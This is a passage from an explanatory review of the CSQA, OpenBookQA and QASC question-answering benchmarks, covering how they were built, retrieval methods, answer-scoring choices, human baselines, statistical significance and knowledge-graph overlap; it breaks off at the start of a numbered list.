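The first fact in each pair came from a list of 928 seed facts. Khot and colleagues selected these by hand because they had noticed that good seed facts tended to produce good questions. They took 356 from WorldTree, the source of OBQA's book, and 449 from the CK-12 Foundation, which publishes school materials. They took the other 123 from their own extension of WorldTree to middle-school science.

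The second fact came from a much larger collection. The researchers started with 73 million web documents, split them into sentences, and removed non-English text and leftover parts of web pages, such as addresses and menus. About 17 million sentences remained.

A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a seed fact and searched the large collection for a sentence to combine with it. Software checked every step. Khot and colleagues illustrate this with the seed fact "pesticides cause pollution":

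1. The worker searches for a second fact. The software rejects "Tigers are fierce and harmful animals" because it shares no important word with the seed fact, and accepts "Air pollution harms animals".
2. The worker combines the two facts into a new one, which must leave out the word that links them. "Pesticides can harm animals" is acceptable, but "pollutants can harm animals" is not.
3. The worker turns the new fact into a question, "What can harm animals?", with the answer "pesticides". The software would reject the answer "pollution", since the second fact alone supports it.
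4. The worker adds three distractors, in this case manure, grain and hay. At least one must fool at least one of two programs, a retrieval solver or a BERT model, into preferring it to the right answer.

In this example, the retrieval solver wrongly chose "manure". Manure can also cause pollution, so even the example used to explain the process has a debatable distractor.

Letting workers choose the second fact made the two facts more likely to combine naturally. Khot and colleagues had first tried having different workers write the question and the distractors, but the results were poor, partly because the second group's distractors had little to do with the question. The combined task paid $1.25 per question, plus a $0.25 bonus if both programs answered it incorrectly. 62 workers wrote 11,021 questions.

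Five other workers then answered each question. The researchers dropped any question that two or more workers got wrong or considered unanswerable, which left 7,660. They later brought back 2,774 of the rejected questions with new distractors, reasoning that many had failed only because a distractor was also correct.

The finished dataset averages almost 11 questions per seed fact, so its creators kept questions from similar seed facts in the same split.

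### Searching in two steps

The usual search by shared words works poorly on QASC. According to the paper's appendix, at least one of the gold facts had fewer than three words in common with the question and correct answer in 82.5% of the questions, ignoring common words such as "the". (The main text gives 96%, which the appendix lists for fewer than four words.)

Khot and colleagues therefore designed a search that uses new words from one sentence to find another. It runs separately for each option. For the question "What can trigger immune response?" and the option "transplanted organs", it works as follows:

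1. Search with the words of the question and the option, and keep the 20 best sentences. One of them might be "Anything that can trigger an immune response is called an antigen."
2. For each of these sentences, note which words are new and which words of the question and option are still missing. Here "antigen" is new, and "transplanted" and "organs" are missing.
3. Search for up to four more sentences that each contain at least one new word and at least one missing word. "Antigens are found on cancer cells and the cells of transplanted organs" meets both conditions.
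4. Discard pairs that do not mention both the question and the option. Rank the rest by adding the search scores of their two sentences, and keep the ten best different sentences.

With 20 first sentences and up to four partners for each, the search forms at most 80 pairs. It doesn't check whether a pair makes sense. Any shared word can link two sentences, so the search can also join unrelated ones.

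The two-step search retrieved both gold facts among its ten sentences for 44.4% of the questions, compared with 2.9% for a one-step search. It retrieved at least one of them for 69.9%, compared with 42.0%. The one-step search did badly partly because each sentence had to share a word with both the question and the answer. Neither antigen fact does, since one mentions only the immune response and the other only the organs.

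On the development-set questions that had passed the workers' check, which still had four options, fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 63.3% without retrieved sentences, 78.2% with one-step retrieval and 86.4% with two-step retrieval. The 63.3% score seems to come from a slightly different version of BERT-Large, so the comparison is not exact.

The one-step search hardly ever found both gold facts, yet accuracy was about 15 points higher with it. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as a single helpful sentence or a different pair of facts that supports the same answer. A higher score with retrieved text is therefore weak evidence that the model combined the two facts behind the question.

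### Distractors that fool BERT

A score of 86.4% left little room for improvement on a new benchmark, so Khot and colleagues kept the workers' questions unchanged but made the options harder and increased their number from four to eight.

The new distractors are correct answers to other QASC questions. For each question, the researchers took answers from the 300 questions whose source facts were least similar, to reduce the risk of adding a second correct option. They kept only answers about as long as the correct one, so that length would not reveal it. They then used a BERT model to select the 30 or so that it scored as most plausible.

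Two further BERT models ranked these candidates. Distractors that both models scored above the correct answer came first, followed by those that only one did, and the size of the difference in scores broke ties. For example, if both models give the correct answer a probability of 0.20, a distractor that gets 0.25 from each model ranks above one that gets 0.40 from one and 0.10 from the other.

| Version of the questions | One-step retrieval | Two-step retrieval |
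|---|---|---|
| Four options, written by workers | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Eight options, with random additions | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| Eight options, chosen to fool BERT | 61.7% | 72.9% |

These are development scores for a fine-tuned BERT-Large model. Doubling the number of options made little difference when the added options were random. Choosing them to fool BERT lowered the two-step score by another 10.4 points. The four-option version does not contain exactly the same questions as the final dataset, so comparing the two rows with eight options is probably fairer.

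Distractors that are hard for BERT can look absurd to a person. For example, the question about what forms caverns by seeping through rock has the distractors "At the peak of a mountain" and "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen". The drop in accuracy measures difficulty for one family of models, and the same distractors may not mislead a different kind of model.

Some distractors could also be correct by accident. For the development and test sets, three workers reviewed the candidates, and the researchers removed any that at least one worker considered a valid answer. The researchers also dropped about 20% of the questions in these sets because too many options seemed valid or the workers had not selected the official answer. The training questions did not get this check, so more of them may have two defensible answers.

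### Scores on the finished dataset

Khot and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-Large on the final training questions, varying the search method and the size of the text collection. The larger collection added 14 million science-related sentences to QASC's 17 million.

| Search | Sentences searched | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 17 million | 53.2% |
| One step | 31 million | 57.0% |
| Two steps | 31 million | 58.3% |
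| Two steps | 17 million | 67.0% |

More text helped the one-step search, probably because a larger collection was more likely to include a single sentence that answered the question. The extra text hurt the two-step search, which was more likely to follow an irrelevant word to an irrelevant sentence. Searching twice added almost 14 points with the smaller collection but only 1.3 with the larger one.

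The best model in the paper scored 73.2%, about 20 points below the human score of 93%. It used two-step retrieval, the extra training questions from other tests, and a version of BERT trained to fill in whole hidden words instead of fragments. All the BERT models in this comparison received retrieved sentences, so the paper doesn't show how BERT scores on the finished dataset without them.

*UnifiedQA* (2020) reports scores for another question answering model with and without retrieved sentences. The "Large" version scored 43.3% on QASC without them and 62.6% with them. On OBQA, retrieved sentences lowered the same model's score from 68.4% to 54.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that QASC's sentence collection is known to contain sentences that support the answers to its questions.

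Newer models do not always score higher than the best BERT model. The ten models tested in *BenchMarker*, including GPT-5, averaged about 60% on QASC. BERT was fine-tuned on QASC questions, while these models were prompted without fine-tuning, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared ways of giving three models the knowledge in QASC's 17 million sentences. The models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, scored between 34% and 46% unaided, depending on the model and the branch of science. Retrieval raised the scores to between 60% and 76%. Further pretraining on the same sentences changed the scores by about two points at most. However, it adjusted only a small set of added weights, and fuller training might have done more.

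Models fine-tuned on QASC questions did best, scoring between 78% and 87% without retrieved sentences. They may have learned some science from the questions, but they may also have learned what a correct QASC answer tends to look like. Yang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning makes these two explanations hard to separate.

### How many questions need both facts?

The software checks were meant to ensure that each question needed both of its facts, but they only compared words, so a question could pass even if a reader didn't need both. Khot and colleagues therefore examined 50 questions from the finished dataset. Seven needed only one fact, and another four used neither of the gold facts. These 11 questions are 22% of the sample, but because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 35%.

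In two of the remaining 39 questions, the wording named both relations, so a program could read the steps from the question. That left 37 of the 50 working as intended. By comparison, the wording gave both relations in 47 of 50 questions from HotpotQA, an earlier test that requires facts from two Wikipedia pages. QASC questions reveal the steps much less often, but a correct answer to a randomly chosen one still doesn't guarantee that the model needed two facts.

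### Valid chains and correct answers

Each QASC question comes with one pair of gold facts, but other pairs may support the answer equally well. Jhamtani and Clark created the eQASC dataset to identify which retrieved pairs support the answer. They ran the two-step search with each question and its correct answer, kept up to ten sentence pairs, and asked three crowd workers to judge whether each pair formed a reasonable chain of reasoning.

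The answer to one question, about what eats krill and plankton, is sponges. A valid chain pairs the statement that filter feeders eat krill and plankton with the statement that sponges are filter feeders. An invalid chain pairs the statement that whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, with the statement that sponges contain microscopic animals. Both pairs share many words with the question and answer, so the search can't distinguish between them.

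The workers judged about 26% of the 98,780 chains to be valid. For 24% of the questions, none of the candidate chains was valid. This was mainly a failure of the search, since every QASC question was designed to have a valid pair of facts somewhere in the collection.

Jhamtani and Clark also trained a BERT model to rank the most convincing chain first. Its first choice was valid for 54% of the questions, and for 82% when they added the gold pair to the candidates. The model had seen other gold pairs in training, always labeled as valid, so it may have recognized their style to some extent.

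The search often found a valid chain other than the gold pair of facts. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds*, calculated that the gold pair was among eQASC's ten candidates for only 31.1% of the development questions, whereas 76% had some valid chain. The rate at which a search finds the gold facts, such as the 44.4% for two-step retrieval, therefore underestimates how often it finds useful ones. The 31.1% is lower than the 44.4% partly because the two gold facts had to appear together as a pair. It rose to 46.5% when many more candidates were considered.

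Models had reached about 90% accuracy on QASC by the time Storks and colleagues were writing, so the 76% is not a limit on accuracy. It comes from Jhamtani and Clark's search, which started from the correct answer and looked for support, whereas a question answering model has to choose among eight options. The model can choose correctly without a valid chain if it learned the fact in pretraining or can rule out the other seven options.

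The workers' instructions also made valid chains rarer. Workers were supposed to reject a pair if one of its sentences was enough to justify the answer, even though that sentence would be very useful to a model answering the question. Jhamtani and Clark also counted a chain as invalid when the workers reached no majority.

Storks and colleagues concluded that explaining QASC answers is harder than giving them, because a model can answer 90% of the questions correctly but only 76% have a valid chain in eQASC's pool. The comparison is rough, because the pool comes from a simple word-matching search limited to ten candidates. Still, such a model must answer at least 14% of all questions correctly without a valid chain from the pool. It may have found better sentences elsewhere, or it may not have needed two facts.

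## How are answers scored and results reported?

The same language model can score 43% or 83% on OBQA, depending on how researchers turn its output into an answer. The model assigns probabilities to text, and researchers can reasonably use those probabilities to select an answer in several ways. Papers also differ in which questions they test on, what they give the model and which human score they compare its score with.

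### Scoring the text of each option

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use a CSQA question to explain the problem: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" Their version lists four options: coffee cup, whirlpool bath (the right answer), cup and puddle.

A fine-tuned model such as BERT gives each option a score, and the formula described earlier turns the scores into probabilities. If the bath scores 3, the puddle and the cup 1 each, and the coffee cup 0, the bath's probability is 76%. The model has been trained to score right answers higher, so an unusual phrase is at no particular disadvantage.

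A base model has no such score. Researchers instead measure how probable each option is as a continuation of the question. For a question x and an option y made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the raw probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

Each extra word multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Length normalization compensates by taking the nth root of the probability for an option of n words, which gives an average probability per word. (Models count tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Another method corrects for how common the option's text is by dividing P(y | x), the option's probability given the question, by its probability after a neutral text. For CSQA, Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:" as the neutral text.

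The invented numbers below show how the three methods can disagree.

| Option | Raw probability | Average per word | Probability after neutral text | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.00001 | 400 |
| Puddle | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| Cup | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 |
| Coffee cup | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The puddle has the highest raw probability. Length normalization ranks the bath first, but it also moves the coffee cup from last place to second, only because "cup" is easy to predict after "coffee". The corrected score also ranks the bath first, because the question makes that phrase 400 times more likely.

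Holtzman and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-3 models of several sizes, without fine-tuning the models or giving them solved examples or OBQA's book. The CSQA scores are for the development set.

| Benchmark | Parameters (weights) | Raw | Length-normalized | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 2.7 billion | 33.2% | 36.0% | 44.7% |
| CSQA | 175 billion | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OBQA | 2.7 billion | 17.2% | 27.2% | 42.8% |
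| OBQA | 175 billion | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

On OBQA, the smallest model with corrected scores beat a model 65 times its size with raw scores. Length normalization helped more on OBQA than on CSQA, where it lowered the largest model's accuracy. OBQA's options average about three words, compared with one and a half in CSQA, so length probably matters more on OBQA.

The smallest model's raw score on OBQA was below the 25% expected from guessing. Another of the team's tests suggests that this is because OBQA's right answers tend to be less common phrases than its distractors, which raw scoring penalizes. When the largest model chose the option most probable after the neutral text, without using the question, it was right only 10.6% of the time.

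### Do competing wordings explain the low scores?

Holtzman and colleagues argue that raw scores are low because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. For the question about submerging oneself, a model might assign a high probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving less for the listed answer "whirlpool bath".

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that this competition can't change the answer when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other text. Even if the whole 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle" and were added to its score, "puddle" would only reach 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

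The team applied this test to six models on CSQA, OBQA and MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. When the prompt included the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. For base models, showing the options raised their total probability but sometimes lowered the models' accuracy.

The correction has its own bias because it lowers the score of any option that the model rates as a likely answer to many different questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it helped when the prompt did not include the options. It generally lowered accuracy for models that did better with the options in the prompt.

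### Choosing a letter

Researchers can have a model compare the options and answer with a letter, as most people would. They list the lettered options in the prompt and check which letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next word. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) compares this method with the three text-based ones. The table shows OBQA accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt and no book.

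| Model | Raw | Length-normalized | Corrected | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0% | 46.8% | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) | 41.8% | 49.6% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex (trained further on computer code) | 43.0% | 51.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Codex scored much higher with the letter method, while GPT-3 scored lower. The method requires a model to work out the right answer and then connect it to its letter, a skill that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) and earlier work call symbol binding. GPT-3 was poor at this. On one question it chose A when A was pizza, and it still chose A after the options were reordered so that A was French beans.

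Robinson and colleagues measured the skill by presenting 100 OBQA questions with the options in all 24 possible orders and calculating how often a model gave its most frequent answer. Codex and InstructGPT were far more consistent than GPT-3. A low letter score may therefore mean that a model can't use the letters properly, even if it knows the answer.

On CSQA, the letter method made less difference. Given 79 solved questions in the prompt, Codex scored 83.2% with letters and 78.6% with the best of three text-based methods. CSQA's short options may be the reason, since Robinson and colleagues noticed that text-based scoring did relatively well on other datasets with one-word options. The comparison also favors text-based scoring because the team chose the best of the three methods by their scores on the test questions.

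Another experiment confirms that text-based scores depend on how the options look. Randomly changing the capitalization of letters within the options, which leaves their meaning intact, lowered Codex's corrected OBQA score from 65.2% to 49.6%. Its letter score fell only from 82.4% to 79.8%.

The letter method also takes less compute because it runs the model only once per question. Raw or length-normalized scoring takes five runs for a CSQA question and eight for a QASC question, which has eight options. Corrected scoring takes ten runs for CSQA and sixteen for QASC.

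### Reading a written answer

Researchers can also let the model write freely and use a program to find the answer in its reply. This suits models that explain their reasoning before choosing, but the program needs rules for awkward cases. If the model writes "a bathtub" and that doesn't exactly match any option, the program could mark it wrong, match it to the most similar option or leave the question out of the total. A program that takes the first letter or option mentioned can also pick the wrong one when a reply discusses two options before choosing.

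Fine-tuning largely prevents models from writing answers that match none of the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that a T5 model fine-tuned on question answering wrote one of the given options for 99.4% of the questions in OBQA's validation set, or all but about three of 500. Prompted models may follow the format less reliably, so their results should be reported with the parsing rules and the number of replies that could not be parsed.

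### A common standard

The scoring method can affect a model's score more than the knowledge a researcher wants to test. Giving Mihaylov and colleagues' network the core fact raised its OBQA score by 5.6 points, whereas scoring Codex on answer letters instead of raw answer text raised its score by 40 points. A fair comparison therefore scores models with and without added knowledge in the same way.

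If an added fact mentions an answer option, such as "whirlpool bath", a model may assign that answer a higher probability because the words are already in its input. Text-based scoring would then favor that answer even if the fact had nothing to do with the question. It would be useful to know whether a gain persists under more than one scoring method.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open standard because research groups were testing models on the same benchmarks in different ways, which made claims about the best model impossible to reproduce. The standard specifies the prompt format, solved examples, probability normalization and task form. It uses answer text to score smaller base models and lettered options to score larger models that can use them. This keeps a small model's weak symbol binding, the ability to link an answer to its letter, from masking its knowledge,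 but it also means that two models' scores may come from different methods.

### What a result should state

Papers should specify which set of questions a score is for, especially on CSQA, where many papers test on former training questions because the official test answers are hidden. This unofficial "in-house" split, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves about 13% fewer questions for training. Other papers report scores on the development set. Codex scored 83.2% on questions with public answers but 76.6% on the official test. With more than a thousand questions in each sample, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The hidden questions may be harder, or Codex may have seen some of the public ones in training, which a later section covers.

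QASC's development and test sets also differ in difficulty. All seven BERT models that Khot and colleagues report did worse on the test set, by 4.0 to 8.3 points. Choosing settings on the development set usually inflates its score a little, but they tried only a few. The test set may cover harder topics, since they kept questions about similar facts in the same set. Comparing a new model's development score with an older model's test score would therefore favor the new model.

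The facts supplied to the model matter just as much. A paper using QASC should report whether the model could search the dataset's own sentences and whether it also had other text. The same applies to the core fact and the book on OBQA.

Extra training data can also make a comparison unclear. Khot and colleagues compared their models with AristoBertV7, then a leading system on several leaderboards. It had trained on about 97,000 questions from other tests and searched a text collection roughly 100 times the size of QASC's, yet it scored 62.6%. A BERT model with neither advantage searched QASC's collection in two steps and scored 67.0%. The systems differed in at least four ways, including the version of BERT, so the scores alone don't show how much the two-step search contributed.

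For prompted models, solved examples in the prompt play a similar role. With letter scoring, Codex's OBQA score rose from 72.0% with no examples to 81.6% with one and 87.0% with 83. Its CSQA score rose from 72.0% to 78.9% and then 83.2%. Adding facts to a prompt can leave room for fewer examples, which may make the facts look less useful than they are.

Readers also need to know whether a score comes from a single model or an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models and so tends to cancel out some of their individual mistakes. If only the knowledge-enhanced system is an ensemble, part of its gain may come from combining models rather than from the added knowledge. A single model can get a similar benefit by answering the same question several times. For example, Robinson and colleagues describe a system called Atlas that reads the options in several orders and adds up the resulting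 probabilities.

A paper should report how many times the researchers trained the model and whether the score is an average or the best run. When Mihaylov and colleagues gave the model the core fact, their five runs varied so much that the best one would typically score about 2.7 points above the average, which is about half of the gain from the fact. The CSQA paper plots the best of three runs in its estimate of how much more training data would help BERT-Large, because the model's training was unstable.

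Under Mihaylov and colleagues' scoring, a program that reports a tie between k options earns 1/k of a point if one of them is correct. A program that always reports a four-way tie therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

### Why the human scores are not comparable

Papers often compare a model with "human performance", but the three benchmarks measured it differently.

| Benchmark | Human score | What it measures |
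|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 88.9% | Majority vote of five people on 100 questions |
| OBQA | 91.7% | Cautious estimate of one person's average accuracy |
| QASC | 93.0% | Not explained in the paper |

For CSQA, five crowd workers answered each of 100 random questions, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The workers had not written any questions and needed no qualification test. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single voter. If people made mistakes independently, five people who were each right 74% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 89% of questions. In practice, several people are likely to get the same ambiguous question wrong, so individual accuracy was probably above 74%.

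The CSQA score is also imprecise. With only 100 questions, the true value could plausibly be between 81% and 94%. It's also unclear how 100 questions could give 88.9%. Perhaps one question was left out, since 88 correct out of 99 gives that figure, or ties earned partial credit.

For OBQA, Mihaylov and colleagues reused the answers of the five workers who had checked each question. The workers' average accuracy on the 500 test questions was 94.7%, and the researchers subtracted three points to be cautious. They justified the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true value. The chance that the observed average is more than t too high is at most

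exp(−2nt²)

With 500 questions and five answers each, n is 2,500. For t = 0.03, the limit is about 1.1%.

This calculation leaves out a source of bias. Questions had to pass the four-out-of-five check, and lucky answers helped some of them pass. If people had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, their observed accuracy on the questions that passed would be about 92.9%. The three-point margin happens to be about the right size to cancel this bias.

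A second check, with five new answers to each of 100 test questions, provides better evidence. These workers scored 91.6%, almost the same as the official estimate. New workers scored 90.2% on a sample from the development set and 88.6% on one from the training set.

The QASC paper reports a human score of 93.0% but doesn't specify, in the main text or the appendices, who answered, how many questions they saw, or whether the figure is an average or the result of a vote. The acknowledgments thank four people for "initial human evaluations". One of them had also been the expert annotator for OBQA's development and test questions. If the 93.0% comes from these four, it may reflect the performance of experienced colleagues more than that of typical adults.

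A model that scores 90% is above the human score on CSQA, just below it on OBQA, and below it on QASC. This doesn't mean that the model is better than people at everyday knowledge and worse at school science, because the human scores were measured differently. The CSQA score comes from a small group's vote, while the OBQA score is that of an average person.

### How large a gain has to be

A test set is only a sample of the questions that its makers could have written. For an accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% interval extends on either side by about

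1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is 2.6 points on OBQA's 500 test questions, 1.9 points on QASC's 920 and 1.7 points on CSQA's 1,140. A reported 90% on OBQA is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 87% to 93%.

When two models answer the same questions, it is more informative to look at the individual answers. Suppose an unaided model gets 88% on OBQA and the knowledge-enhanced version gets 90%. That is a rise from 440 correct answers to 450. The added facts may have fixed 25 wrong answers and spoiled 15 right ones. McNemar's test asks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance, and it uses only the questions on which the two models differ:

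(25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5

If the facts made no difference, an imbalance at least this large would appear about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), so the result does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The same two-point rise would be more convincing if adding the facts had corrected 12 answers and made only 2 wrong. The statistic would then be 7.1, with a p-value of about 0.01. A larger test set also helps. If the facts corrected 5% of the answers on CSQA's official test and made 3% wrong, the statistic would be 5.7, with a p-value of about 0.02. Readers can't run this test if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

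Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs. Repeating the training five times shows how much the score depends on random choices during training, but not how much it depends on which questions are in the test, because all five models answer the same 500. Either could produce a small gain, so both need to be checked.

### Scores from 2018 to 2026

Accuracy rose quickly in the first few years. The table shows selected results. Its 2020 and 2022 scores for CSQA and OBQA come from Robinson and colleagues' comparison.

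| Benchmark | Year | Model | Accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 2019 | BERT-Large | 55.9% | Fine-tuned |
| CSQA | 2020 | UnifiedQA | 79.1% | Fine-tuned, official test |
| CSQA | 2022 | Codex | 76.6% | Prompted, official test |
| CSQA | 2026 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.2% | Small model, prompted |
| OBQA | 2018 | Simple neural network | 50.2% | Trained on OBQA, no facts |
| OBQA | 2019 | BERT-Large | 72.0% | Fine-tuned, with retrieval |
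| OBQA | 2020 | UnifiedQA | 87.2% | Fine-tuned |
| OBQA | 2022 | Codex | 87.0% | 83 solved examples, no book |
| OBQA | 2025 | Mistral-Large | 89.4% | General-purpose model |
| QASC | 2020 | BERT-Large | 73.2% | Fine-tuned, two-step retrieval |
| QASC | 2022 | Leading models | About 90% | Conditions vary |
| QASC | 2026 | Mistral-7B and Llama 2 | 78% to 87% | Fine-tuned, no retrieval |

On OBQA, the best score in this selection rose by 37 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about two points in the next five years. With 500 questions, a two-point difference between strong models could easily be due to chance. Some later scores on CSQA and QASC are lower than earlier ones because the newer models were smaller or were not fine-tuned, so the table does not show that progress reversed.

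The change from fine-tuning to prompting matters as much as the rise in scores. Codex almost matched the best fine-tuned system on OBQA without being fine-tuned on any OBQA questions. A knowledge-enhanced model now has to improve on a model that may already have learned most of the facts.

### Who still uses these benchmarks

Several papers from 2026 use the datasets for purposes other than ranking the strongest models. Junias and Pacheco built harder questions from CSQA, *BenchMarker* looked for flaws in the benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues used QASC to compare retrieval with further training. A benchmark can be useful for these purposes even if the best models have little room left to improve.

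At the other extreme, the questions can be too hard to tell models apart. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model. It dropped CSQA because every version of the model defaulted to the most common answer class, which probably means choosing the same letter each time. It also dropped OBQA, where the eight scores differed by at most about half a point, or two or three questions.

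The small models may still have had some common sense. If the test used letters, difficulty matching letters to answers could have produced the same result, and text-based scoring might have revealed some differences. The researchers kept five other benchmarks partly because their scores varied and followed a plausible order relative to another measure of model quality. Choosing benchmarks this way is practical, but it makes agreement between the two measures less surprising.

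Some commonsense research leaves out all three datasets. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models on four other widely used commonsense benchmarks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They scored the options by length-normalized probability, which they acknowledge has flaws, to treat very different tasks the same way.

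## Why are knowledge-enhanced models tested on these three, and why is a gain read as reasoning?

The three benchmarks supply different amounts of the knowledge needed to answer their questions. CSQA supplies none, OBQA's book supplies one part, and QASC's text collection includes both facts behind each question.

Testing on all three can help locate a method's weakness. If a method raises scores on QASC but not on CSQA, it may depend on a text collection known to contain the right sentences. If it raises OBQA scores only when given the core fact, its search is probably poor.

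Papers usually give a simpler reason for choosing these benchmarks. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2020) uses CSQA and OBQA because both require knowledge of the world and an understanding of the text. *Knowledge Fusion and Semantic Knowledge Ranking for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) uses OBQA and QASC, which it describes as requiring outside knowledge and the ability to combine it. *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* tests HGN on all three and a fourth benchmark. HGN is a model that takes facts from ConceptNet and uses a language model to fill in missing links between concepts.

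### What a gain on all three adds

A method that improves results on all three benchmarks is less likely to be fitted to the source of one dataset. HGN uses ConceptNet for all three, but only CSQA's questions come from ConceptNet. A gain on OBQA or QASC therefore can't come from finding the triples that the question writers started with.

The three benchmarks are not independent. OBQA and QASC both draw on WorldTree, and Clark, Khot and Sabharwal worked on both datasets. Crowd workers wrote the questions for all three benchmarks, so a shortcut common in crowd-written questions could raise scores on all three.

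Some models are also trained on one benchmark before being tested on another. *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) reports that training its OBQA model on CSQA questions first improved the model's score. The 97,000 extra questions that Khot and colleagues used to train BERT for QASC included questions from OBQA. Gains by such models on two benchmarks are weaker evidence than two independent results.

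The baseline can also differ between benchmarks. On OBQA and QASC, HGN's graph component was added to models that already retrieved text, so any gain is what ConceptNet contributes beyond the retrieved sentences. *Knowledge Fusion and Semantic Knowledge Ranking* reports gains of 2.2% on OBQA and 7.28% on QASC over the best earlier systems, rather than over the same model without facts.

### When the facts and the questions share a source

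Many of the knowledge-enhanced models tested on CSQA use ConceptNet. Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, noticed that searching ConceptNet for links between a question and its options could recover the triples the question was written from.

One of their examples asks where a revolving door is convenient for two-way travel but also serves as a security measure. The options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. The search found that revolving doors are located in all of these places (for the department store, it matched only "store"). These triples don't single out the right answer, the bank, but the search also found that banks are related to security, which helps.

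Recovering the original triples therefore doesn't necessarily reveal the answer. Researchers at Tel-Aviv University warn that a model may gain a more direct advantage by using ConceptNet to rule out the distractor a worker made up. This would not have worked for the revolving door question, since all five options had a link, but it could work for others.

Ma and colleagues added ConceptNet triples to a BERT-based network that compares the options with one another. Its accuracy on the CSQA development set rose from 64.1% to 67.3%, averaged over three training runs. Without the triples, the network got 35.9% of the questions wrong. If it chose the worker's distractor in a quarter of these errors, that would be about 9% of all questions, so ruling out some of these distractors could account for the whole 3.2-point gain. The paper doesn't report which distractors the network chose.

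The same approach did not help on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues from English exams. Adding ConceptNet lowered the network's test score from 69.8% to 69.6%. Even on 196 DREAM questions that annotators had labeled as needing common sense, it added only about three correct answers overall.

The team also tried ATOMIC, a graph of if-then statements about events and how people react to them. Training BERT on ATOMIC before CSQA lowered its score to 61.2%. Training it on sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, ConceptNet's predecessor, raised the score to 65.2%, and adding ConceptNet triples raised it to 69.0%.

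Ma and colleagues concluded that outside knowledge helps only when it is the type the questions need. As further evidence, they noted that training on ATOMIC, which covers desires, improved accuracy on CSQA questions about desires. But these improvements were one question out of 28 in one category and two out of 27 in another.

A knowledge graph can legitimately help a model by covering the same subject matter as the questions. ConceptNet does this for CSQA, but it is also the source of the CSQA questions, so a gain from ConceptNet could come from the overlap in subject matter or from its having been used to write the questions.

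In *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) trained language models on practice questions made from triples in several knowledge graphs. They then tested the models on five benchmarks without training them on the benchmarks' own questions. Two of the benchmarks shared a source with the practice questions, since CSQA comes from ConceptNet and SocialIQA from ATOMIC. The other three were created independently of the graphs.

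| Benchmarks | RoBERTa-large before practice | After practice | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that share a source | 46.1% | 65.0% | 35% |
| Three created independently | 63.5% | 68.0% | 12% |

RoBERTa-large had more room to improve on the first pair, partly because those questions have more options. The difference is still large in the last column, which partly adjusts for this.

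Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that practice questions are most effective on benchmarks that overlap little with the graphs. They base this on T5-3b, which beat RoBERTa-large by 6.7 points on the independent benchmarks and 2.6 points on the other two after both had practiced. But T5-3b has eight times as many parameters, so its lead may come from what it had learned before the practice questions. In the table, practice questions help a single model more on the benchmarks that overlap more with the graphs.

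The CSQA leaderboard lists models that use ConceptNet separately. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports that the best model with ConceptNet scored 79.5% at the time and the best one without it scored 79.3%, a difference of about two test questions. A model could therefore reach nearly the same score without ConceptNet, but the comparison doesn't measure how much ConceptNet helps, because the two systems used different language models.

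### From a higher score to reasoning

When a paper describes a model as "reasoning" over facts, the word may refer only to a certain calculation. HGN repeatedly updates a vector for each concept in its graph using the vectors of linked concepts, giving less weight to links that seem irrelevant. This is called reasoning over the graph, but the calculation alone doesn't show that the network combines facts to reach a conclusion.

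The usual argument that it does has five steps. For the QASC question about what differential heating of air can be harnessed for, they would be:

1. The question does not state the answer or the facts needed to find it.
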